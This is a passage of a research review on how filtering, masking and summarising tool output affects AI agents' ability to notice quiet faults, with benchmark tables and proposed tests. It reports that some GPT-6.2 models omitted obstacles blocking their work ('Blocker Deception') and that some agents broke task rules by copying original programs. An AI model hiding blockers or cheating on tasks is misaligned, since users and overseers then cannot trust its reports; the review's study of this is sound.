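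Most of the models in these experiments are weaker than the best of late 2026. Sun and colleagues tested models that are now outdated, and Kraishan tested small or older ones, as did Engländer and colleagues. The strongest models were in ToolMaze, which included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet completed 77% of tasks with the standard prompt and working tools, so a general lack of ability does not explain its 5.75% on temporary quiet faults.

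Zhu and colleagues also compared six open models of different sizes. With each tenfold increase in size, task completion with working tools rose by about 17.9 points, but recovery from faults rose by only 4.9 points. The models came from several developers and differ in much more than size, and the recovery figure covers loud faults as well as quiet ones. The comparison is a reason not to assume that noticing improves as fast as general ability, but it isn't enough to predict how a particular new model will do.

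### Noticing, acting and reporting

An agent can notice a problem and fix it without telling anyone, or mention it and continue without acting on it. The experiments measure different steps in this process, so their percentages aren't interchangeable.

| Source | What counts as a success | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, on noticing | The agent writes that something is wrong | Agents that notice and say nothing |
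| Engländer and colleagues | The agent issues a command that refers to the solution | Agents that notice the solution and decide against using it |
| Zhu and colleagues | The agent recovers from the fault | Agents that notice the fault but can't get around it |
| Sun and colleagues, accept-or-reject test | The agent rejects a wrong answer when asked to judge it | Whether the agent would have checked without being asked |

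Agents may notice an anomaly without telling the user, and newer models aren't necessarily better at this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. A missing file usually produces an error message, so the models probably noticed the obstacle, though the finding doesn't prove it. The section heading "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests that the company regards such omissions as a matter of honesty as well as attention.

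For the user, an unreported problem can be as bad as one the agent never saw. Suppose an agent reads "3,112 rows skipped" in the job log, fails to recover the rows and reports only that the load has finished. The user is no better off than if the harness had cut line 340. Giving the agent the full log or a warning wouldn't help in this case, but the harness could also send the warning to the user.

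Reporting may be easier to improve with instructions than noticing was in Kraishan's test. OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

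## Can a filter tell in advance which lines will matter?

An agent can notice or report only what the filter lets through, so the filter has to assess each line's importance before the agent has used any of them. Decades ago, control-room researchers doubted that a fixed rule could do this. Newer filters use a language model to assess each line against the agent's current task, which partly addresses that doubt.

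### Why importance depends on the situation

*Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, sets out three explanations of data overload, each with its own remedy. The first is clutter, which designers should reduce by showing less. The second is lack of time, which automation can ease by taking over some of the work. The third is that nobody knows beforehand which data will be informative, because the meaning of a reading depends on its context. Woods and colleagues argue that any remedy has to deal with this third problem.

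The main example is a 1977 printout from a radio telescope in Ohio, which showed the signal strength in 50 channels every 12 seconds. A blank meant the background level, digits up to nine meant stronger signals, and letters meant anything higher. One channel read 6, E, Q, U, J, 5, and an astronomer wrote "Wow!" next to it. The U stood for 30 times the background. The signal's rise and fall matched the telescope's reception pattern, which suggested a source fixed against the stars.

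A filter that kept only high values would have kept those six characters but removed the ordinary values that helped make them interesting. The astronomers used those ordinary values to conclude that the signal was narrow, because it appeared in only one channel, and intermittent, because a steady source would have appeared twice, a few minutes apart.

An alarm's importance also depends on context. Low pressure is expected during an emergency shutdown but may need urgent action while the plant is running, so any fixed priority for a low-pressure alarm will be wrong in one of the two situations. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* lists changes in operating mode, along with major upsets, as times when operators face an avalanche of alarms. One would expect this when the mode changes if the alarm limits suit only one mode.

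In the later journal version of their report, Woods and colleagues state the constraint on designers as "organisation precedes selectivity", meaning that a display should first arrange the data to show relationships, events and contrasts. A log display might group lines of the same kind and count them. If 1,190 of the 1,200 lines in the job log differed only in a batch number, the grouped version would have about a dozen lines. One of them would be "3,112 rows skipped", even though nobody had decided that skipped rows mattered. But grouping would also hide a batch that loaded 12 rows instead of 5,000, and the search filter that Weinberger and Hozez tested caused failures when it regrouped lines that another command was about to count.

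### The alarm engineers' answer

The alarm standards handle context by having experts set priorities in advance, during rationalisation, and decide which alarms to suppress in each plant state. This works when the experts have foreseen the state and the control system can recognise it. At Milford Haven, a rule that relied on the valve's displayed position would have used the wrong plant state.

Reviewing alarms also takes a lot of expert time. If five people spent ten minutes on each of Milford Haven's roughly 2,040 alarms, the review would take 340 hours of meetings, or 1,700 hours of work. Reviewing every alarm for each of four operating states would take 6,800 hours of work. Real teams save time by reviewing similar alarms together. The experts may still disagree at the end, as Atkinson's 13 operators did when they agreed on only one alarm in 28.

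A plant has a fixed list of alarms to review, but an agent can run any command on any program and receive wording that no developer has seen. The output therefore has to be judged as it arrives.

### Two filters that judge relevance to the task

In *Squeez*, Kovács (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen 3.5 2B, to filter tool output. The model receives one tool output and a short query, such as a request for the traceback that explains an import error. It returns verbatim the lines that answer the query.

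The training labels came from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Given a task and a tool output, it wrote a query that an agent might have, then marked the smallest block of lines that answered that query. Most of the outputs came from running 14 types of tool on real software projects, and the larger model generated the rest. Kovács reviewed the test examples by hand and removed 111 of 729 for faults such as wrong or overly broad labels, which left 618.

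| Method | Share of needed lines kept | Share of input removed |
|---|---|---|
| Squeez | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, without special training | 75% | 92% |
| Keyword ranking | 22% | 90% |
| First tenth of the lines | 14% | 91% |
| Random tenth | 10% | 91% |
| Last tenth | 5% | 91% |

Keeping the end of the output, as is commonly done with `tail`, did worse than keeping lines at random. About a third of the examples in the full collection are file reads, where the end has no special importance, so the result is weaker evidence against using `tail` on build logs.

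Keeping 86% of the needed lines is good for one output but less reassuring over a whole run. If an agent needs one line from each of ten outputs, and the filter has an independent 86% chance of keeping each line, it keeps all ten only about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). But an agent that suspects a line is missing can ask again. Kovács measured only which lines the filter kept, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown.

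Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner Pro*, did measure completed tasks. Their filter needs no query because it uses the agent's own model:

1. The agent's model reads the whole tool output as usual. In doing so, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, which represents the token in its context.
2. A small added network converts each list into a probability that the token is worth keeping, with an adjustment for the number of lines in the output.
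3. The filter keeps a line if more than half of its tokens score above 0.5.
4. The agent chooses its next step with the full output in view. From the following turn on, the shortened copy replaces it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the 22,609 training examples. Its input was the earlier conversation, the tool call, the output and what the agent did next. Its instructions were to keep the lines the agent used next, along with error messages, test results, and landmarks such as function names and file paths. On average it kept about a third of the lines.

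Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.635 for their filter, which combines the share of needed lines it keeps with the share of kept lines that were needed. They don't report the first share separately. If they calculated F1 over all lines together, the filter could be keeping anywhere from 47% of the needed lines to all of them. F1 is also a poor guide to usefulness. On one file, a version of the filter that kept four isolated lines had a higher F1 than one that kept 30, but a language model judging whether the agent could work from the result gave the four-line version 2 out of 10 and the 30-line version 8.

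The task results are more informative. SWE-QA and SWE-QA-Pro consist of questions about code, Oolong requires the agent to count things in a long file, and SWE-Bench Verified is the set of software repairs that Engländer and colleagues also used.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Result without filter | Result with filter | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-QA | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.71 out of 10 | 7.73 | −34.7% |
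| SWE-QA | MiMo-V2-Flash | 8.02 out of 10 | 7.98 | −6.9% |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.60 out of 10 | 7.84 | −39.4% |
| SWE-QA-Pro | MiMo-V2-Flash | 7.97 out of 10 | 7.86 | −22.6% |
| Oolong | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 81.7% | 80.3% | −13.9% |
| Oolong | MiMo-V2-Flash | 92.4% | 94.6% | −30.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 341 of 500 | 335 of 500 | −13.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | MiMo-V2-Flash | 326 of 500 | 345 of 500 | +7.4% |

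Quality hardly changed, and token use fell in every test but one, where MiMo made about 112 calls per repair with the filter and 95 without it. The token figures for SWE-Bench cover input only. The differences in repairs could be chance, since the standard error on a comparison of this size is about three percentage points if the runs are independent. An older filter, LongCodeZip, cut Qwen's repairs from 341 to 288, a drop much less likely to be chance. It raised MiMo's repairs from 326 to 344, so a filter that suits one model can harm another.

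### What the labels leave out

Both filters adapt to context, which a fixed rule can't do, so they answer part of Woods's objection. But each learned importance from labels based on what the agent was looking for at the time.

Squeez treats a line as worth keeping only if it answers the query. Suppose an agent with the job log asks whether the load finished. The smallest block that answers this is the last line, "completed", so a perfect filter by this criterion would remove "3,112 rows skipped". The filter would keep that line if the agent asked whether any rows were missing, but to ask that, the agent would already have to suspect a problem.

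Kovács's test counts some unrequested warnings as mistakes. In one example, the query was for a conflict between versions of the numpy library, and the 316-line log contained none. Squeez correctly returned nothing. The untrained Qwen 3.5 2B returned unrelated database errors, which counted against it. This scoring is correct for the narrow task, but a developer whose database was failing might have preferred to see those errors.

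SWE-Pruner Pro's labels take account of the agent's next turn but no later ones. A line that the agent first needs ten turns later is marked for keeping only if the labeller had another reason to keep it, for example because it names a function. If the agent overlooked an oddity in the output, its next step made no use of it, so the labeller had less reason to mark it for keeping. The filter may therefore learn to delete what agents tend to overlook. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not examine such cases, and a labeller told to keep errors could have spotted some oddities that the agent missed.

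Two design choices add to the concern. The adjustment for length is based on the belief that losing a few lines from a five-line output is "catastrophic" and losing as many from a 300-line output is "negligible", so it shifts the filter's mistakes toward long outputs. That is reasonable for source code, where neighbouring lines often carry similar information, but the one line about skipped rows would be in a long output. The training data also contain few plain logs and no example longer than 465 lines. Wang and colleagues removed outputs that were only error traces, and the labeller rejected about half of the remaining pool, including pure logs, as having nothing worth keeping.

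SWE-Pruner Pro has a large advantage over Squeez because the agent reads everything once and has a chance to notice an oddity before it is removed. With Squeez, the agent never sees the removed lines. SWE-Pruner Pro's agent can still use the full text to choose its next step, so the risk is mostly to lines whose meaning becomes clear later. For example, "3,112 rows skipped" might look routine until a customer's order turns out to be missing.

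### Why exempting errors is not enough

The usual exemption for output that contains an error, as in TACO and in Zhang and colleagues' masking, doesn't preserve signs of failures that produce no error message. It keeps error messages, most of which agents already treat as problems when they see them.

Kraishan's detection rates give a rough idea of the effect. Imagine 100 loud failures and 100 quiet ones, each with a visible sign somewhere in the output, and a filter that deletes the sign in 30% of the outputs it handles. With the corrected rates of 88% and 44%, agents would catch:

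| Treatment | Loud failures caught | Quiet failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88 | 44 |
| Filter with no exemption | 62 | 31 |
| Filter that exempts errors | 88 | 31 |

The exemption is well worth having because it keeps agents from missing 26 loud failures. It doesn't help with the 13 quiet ones, so all the remaining losses are in the group that agents were already worse at catching. This too is an inference, since Kraishan did not filter anything, the 30% is invented, and a filter might make agents more likely to notice the lines it keeps.

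Developers could widen the exemption to cover other important lines, such as exit codes, counts of skipped items and the number of tests run. A relevance filter can easily misclassify these as boilerplate. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the filter removed the last line of a failed test script's output, which gave the exit code as 1. This did no harm because the filter kept the error trace above it. The example doesn't show whether the filter would have kept the exit code if it had been the only sign of failure. Choosing which lines to exempt is a small rationalisation exercise, and the exemption protects only the signs that someone thought to list.

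### Developers and agents disagree about noise

Developers sometimes delete logging statements, the lines of code that write messages to a program's log. This is the most thorough form of filtering, because the program no longer produces the message and no one can retrieve it later. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, collected 387 such deletions from public Python and Java projects and asked coding agents to make the same kind of change. Each agent received the source file and a description of the goal, but was not told which statements the developer had removed.

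Across eight combinations of agent and model, the agents removed exactly the same logging code as the developers in 26% to 36% of tasks. If unrelated edits also count against them, the match falls to between 11% and 20%. In half to two-thirds of the tasks, they removed something the developers had kept. Yuan and colleagues stress that the developers' version isn't the only reasonable one. Reducing noise was the main reason for only 59 of the 735 removals they classified in the wider collection, so the low match partly reflects disagreement about how to tidy code.

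In one case, a developer removed a noisy warning that a program logged whenever it could not find Conscrypt, a security library used on Android. According to the discussion of the change, Conscrypt is normally absent from the standard Java kit, where another component may do its job, while people extremely rarely remove the default security components from Android. The same message is therefore noise on standard Java but a real warning on Android, and its wording doesn't show which applies. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 left the warning in and deleted messages from some Android version checks instead. OpenHands, an open-source agent, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, removed the warning as the developer had.

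The code still returns an empty value when it finds no Conscrypt, but because of the developer's choice it no longer reports this, so the rare fault on Android is now harder to notice.

Project history helped the agents. When Yuan and colleagues added the commit message (the developer's note on the change) and any discussion, Claude Code's exact matches rose from 26.1% to 42.4% and OpenHands' from 35.9% to 49.9%. The agents still differed from the developers at least half the time, even though a commit message can come close to stating the answer. The gain supports both sides of the older argument, because context does decide which lines matter and experts can supply some of that context by writing it down.

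### Testing filters with planted anomalies

Neither Squeez's benchmark nor SWE-Pruner Pro's measures whether a filter keeps an important line that is unrelated to the task. A developer could test this by planting such lines in recorded tool output. For example, if the agent's task is to find a bug in a date function, the planted lines could show that the disk is 98% full or that a backup has copied no files. The score would be the share of planted lines that the filter keeps.

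A filter that removes 92% of the text would keep about 16 of 200 planted anomalies by chance. If it kept 30 or more, it would almost certainly be responding to something about them. That could just be their oddness, since a planted line can stand out from its surroundings. The test therefore also needs harmless lines that are equally out of place, such as a note that the disk is 40% full. A useful filter would keep many of the anomalies and few of the harmless lines.

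Also planting error messages would show whether the filter keeps only obvious signs of failure. With SWE-Pruner Pro, the agent will have already seen the planted line once, so the test should run for several more turns before giving the agent a reason to need that line.

If a query-based filter such as Squeez rarely keeps anomalies, a developer could add a standing query for anything unexpected. Repeating the test would show how many more anomalies the filter keeps and how much of the 92% saving remains.

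## Does filtering help less as agents become more capable?

Each test of a filter applies only to the agent tested, and developers replace their models every few months. A filter that helps this year's model could be useless or harmful with the next. Several studies have measured how the benefit of removing old tool output varies between models, including some of the strongest models of 2026. Nearly all of these studies count completed tasks, which is a poor measure of whether agents notice errors.

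### Masking across models and search tools

Zhang and colleagues tested observation masking on models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, a rough measure of model size. They replaced tool outputs older than the latest five with placeholders, except for errors, and let agents reopen any page they had already found without searching again.

Most of the tests used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. Zhang and colleagues also varied the search tool. BM25 matches words, Qwen3-Embedding-8B matches meaning, and AgentIR also uses the agent's current reasoning to rank documents. These are some of the results:

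| Search tool | Model | Correct without masking | Correct with masking | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9% | 35.5% | +6.6 | 32.7 |
| BM25 | Qwen3.6-35B | 45.5% | 48.2% | +2.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.9% | 66.3% | +10.4 | 35.5 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.5-35B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.6-35B | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 | 21.4 |
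| AgentIR | GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| AgentIR | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B) | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 57.7 |
| AgentIR | Tongyi-DeepResearch (30B) | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |

With BM25, masking improved the three smallest models by 6.2 to 6.6 points. Their searches found at most 54% of the documents they needed, so the evidence that masking could have helped them notice was often missing. The largest gain was 11.7 points, for a model that had a good search tool but still got over a third of the questions wrong. Pairings of a model and a search tool that already answered more than 70% correctly gained less than four points or, in one case, lost slightly.

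On GAIA, a set of general research questions that agents answered using the live web, GPT-OSS-120B scored 72.8% without masking and 68.0% with it. That is a difference of five questions out of 103, and Tongyi's loss on BrowseComp-Plus is about nine out of 830. Either could easily be chance. The evidence that masking helps less as agents become more capable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it harms capable agents.

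Size alone doesn't predict the gain. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B have the same architecture and number of parameters but were trained differently. With AgentIR, Qwen3.5-35B gained 11.7 points and Qwen3.6-35B gained 3.7. Qwen3.6-35B's gain also varied from 2.7 to 10.4 points depending on the search tool. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on how well the agent already does on the task, but there are exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B gained eight points on another benchmark, xBench-DeepSearch, where it started at 70.0%, and lost 4.8 on GAIA, where it started at 72.8%. Such a small difference in starting scores can hardly explain the opposite results, but chance might, because each benchmark has only about 100 questions.

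### Why the gain shrinks

Zhang and colleagues argue that masking helps weaker models because they can't separate useful evidence from noise themselves, whereas stronger models can do this and sometimes need the text that masking removes. They measured attention in three Qwen agents at the start of each reasoning step. On average, the agents gave 53.7% of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 25.6% to tool output, although tool output made up most of the text. Within the tool output, they attended mainly to the latest results. Agents also tended to reopen the newest page or the first one, and rarely those in between.

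This helps explain why masking is usually safe, but it is less clear why removing text that a model mostly ignores should improve its answers. Part of the gain may come from extra searching, because agents with masking made 20 to 92 more tool calls per question on BrowseComp-Plus and found more of the relevant documents. Average attention is also a poor guide to a rare but important line, which an agent may have no reason to look at until something else goes wrong.

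Some of the decline follows from arithmetic. Let *A* be the share of questions an agent answers correctly without masking, *f* the share of its wrong answers that masking fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that masking breaks. Then

gain = (1 − *A*) × *f* − *A* × *b*

In the pairing that gained 11.7 points, masking fixed about three answers for each one it broke. On 830 questions, that is roughly 146 fixed and 49 broken, so *f* is about 47% and *b* about 9%. An agent with the same *f* and *b* that started at 79.4%, as GPT-OSS-120B did, would gain only about 2.4 points, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. The actual gain was 0.1 points. Most of the drop from 11.7 to 0.1 could therefore occur even if the stronger model were no better at ignoring old text. The calculation is rough, because the questions that a strong agent still gets wrong are probably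 harder to fix, and repeating a run changes some answers even without masking.

Masking can change answers even when the net gain is near zero. For GPT-OSS-120B, Zhang and colleagues found that masking fixed about as many answers as it broke.

### A date that the agent had already seen

One of the broken answers was about the month a singer's marriage ended. The singer had said in an interview that the relationship ended in June 2023 and that this was announced in August. Without masking, GPT-OSS-120B opened the interview and answered June. With masking, it saw both dates in an early search result but never opened the page. By the time it read a news report of the announcement, masking had replaced the search result with a placeholder. It answered August and gave its confidence as 97%, the same as in the run where it was right.

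The agent could have repeated the search and opened the interview, but it had an answer that looked complete and no reason to doubt it. Masking may not be the whole explanation. The agent had written both dates in its reasoning at the third step, and the masking rule leaves reasoning in place, so the correct date was probably still in its context and the agent may have overlooked it.

Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for a similar feature, states that agents don't need older tool results after processing them. The feature clears the oldest results first when the context passes a set length. The importance of some results becomes clear only later, as it did with the singer's dates.

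### Masking compared with summaries

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summaries on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. One version of the agent kept its full history, another masked all but the last ten tool outputs, and a third used a language model to summarise 21 steps at a time, leaving the last ten steps unchanged. The table gives the share of repairs solved and the average cost of an attempt.

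| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |

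Masking and summaries each roughly halved the cost in most cases. The only statistically significant changes in success were for Gemini with reasoning, whose success rate fell four points with masking and nine with summaries. Gemini without reasoning did slightly better with either method, which fits the idea that filtering is more likely to hurt a more capable agent. However, the success rate did not fall for Qwen3-Coder, the strongest model in the test.

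Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without reasoning took 52 steps on average with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries "mask failure signals" that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. They did not test this, and their summary prompt asked for failing tests and error messages, which are such signals. The prompt also asked for a list of unfinished tasks, which might by itself keep an agent working. When they also had the summariser criticise the agent's progress, runs became even longer and success did not improve.

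Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run of each, and had one of 12 recent models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the compressed version. Among failed runs, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical. Summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled were more common in runs that ended early than in runs that used up their steps. So a summary that hides uncertainty may shorten a run, while one that omits facts may lengthen it. These are associations among failures, and many summaries had both faults.

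### Whether stronger models filter for themselves

If models learn to ignore or remove surplus text, developers will have less need to filter it. But people also give stronger models longer tasks, which can fill the context again. Some evidence supports both effects.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, or by 39% when the agent could also save notes. These percentages can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' gains in points without the underlying scores. In 2026, Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reported that performance rose by 11% on average, with 24% fewer input tokens, when Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could write code to filter search results before reading them. Filtering evidently still helped these models, but they chose what to filter themselves.

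Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *CTXAgent*, gave seven newer models tools for condensing their own history and let each model decide when to use them. Each model worked through long sessions of programming tasks with and without the tools. Claude Opus 5.5 condensed its history three or four times in each ordinary session, usually after finishing a task. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never condensed theirs and only replaced some individual results with short notes. According to Busch and colleagues, *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) found that earlier open-weight models did not recognise when their context was degrading, so the best models seem to have improved at this.

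The benefit was mostly lower cost. With the tools, sessions cost 16% to 58% less for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose scores fell by a few percent on the ordinary sessions and rose slightly on the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 71 of 80 dependent programming steps with the tools and 76 without them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 11% lower with the tools on the hard sessions, a difference of at most six of 51 tasks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that the strongest models need a shorter context to do well.

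An experiment on fault diagnosis found a more mixed pattern. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) compared basic tools for root-cause analysis (RCA) with tools that do more of the analysis before the agent sees the result. The best set of the second kind raised three weaker Qwen models' accuracy in locating the fault by 14.4 to 44.8 points. Such tools gave the strongest model, Qwen3.7-Plus, no advantage in locating faults, but the ones that analysed the evidence helped every model identify the type of fault. Whether more capable agents still benefit from filtering may therefore depend on which part of the job the filter does.

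### Whether longer tasks bring the problem back

Agents' tasks have grown. Without the condensing tools, the contexts in Busch and colleagues' ordinary sessions reached 230,000 to 430,000 tokens. Their longest session, with 212 requests, produced about 1.5 million tokens of history, more than a million-token window can hold. In a session that long, some of the history has to be left out, however well the model handles noise.

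*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. The harness replaced an agent's history with a summary when it reached a set limit, which ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest limit, the OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. The limit made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest limit, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

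They also tried clearing older tool outputs between summaries, and scores on the research papers were close to those with summaries alone. No version kept the full history, so this doesn't rule out that whole output would have done better. With two runs per setting and only a few tasks, the experiment could also have missed moderate effects.

Chen and colleagues' results look much worse. After compression, agents finished only 56.7% of tasks they had previously solved every time, and 68.5% when Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, wrote the summaries. But the researchers compressed far more severely and allowed only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so an agent that had to look something up again could run out of steps. Results also depended on where the agent's work was stored. When compression came three-quarters of the way through, agents finished 86.1% of software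 repairs, where the edited files remained, but 34.6% of web searches, where most of the evidence had been in the history.

Salle and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks in general. Agents can recover much of what a summary drops by rereading their own files, which makes long tasks less damaging than they would be if the history were the only record. But if a command prints a warning once, the warning may not be in any file for the agent to reread.

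### Losses that the score doesn't show

The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules, which appeared only once, at the start: agents must not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 on average, yet its score on these tasks hardly changed with the number of summaries. Agents that broke the rules had started before the first summary, so the omissions can't explain when the cheating began.

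An overlooked error in tool output can be just as invisible. Most benchmarks contain few quiet failures, and an agent can often pass despite missing one, as in Kraishan's experiment. Busch and colleagues planted facts in their sessions, and agents recalled nearly all of them when asked for each one directly. Asking directly tests memory more than the ability to notice that something is wrong.

Ordinary benchmarks would be too small to show the effect of filtering even if every missed error caused a failure. Suppose that 2% of tasks contain a quiet failure and that filtering halves the chance of noticing it, from 44% to 22%. Overall success would then fall by 0.44 percentage points. For an agent that solves about half its tasks, reliably detecting that drop would take around 200,000 tasks with the filter and as many without it, while SWE-bench Verified has 500. If every task instead contained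 a planted fault and were scored on whether the agent noticed it, about 70 tasks with the filter and 70 without would be enough.

### Separating filtering from output length

To find out whether filtering helps stronger agents less, a developer could plant the same faults for several generations of models and vary the length of the output separately from the filtering:

| | Whole output | Filtered output |
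|---|---|---|
| Short output | The agent's basic ability to notice the fault | What the filter costs when there is little to remove |
| Long output | How much the extra text hides | Whether the filter recovers what the extra text hid |

The extra text should include harmless warnings as well as progress messages. The developer would need to record whether the line showing the fault survived the filter. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the filter deleted the line or that the agent missed it. Runs without a fault would show how often agents report problems that don't exist.

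If stronger models filter output themselves, the performance gap between short and long unfiltered output should narrow with each generation. If longer tasks cancel that improvement, the gap should narrow at any fixed length but stay wide at the lengths each generation handles in practice. Both could be true, and a developer would then want to know whether models are improving faster than tasks are getting longer. The test should include a model's default reasoning setting as well as its highest, because Gemini 2.5 Flash responded differently to the same filtering with reasoning on and off.
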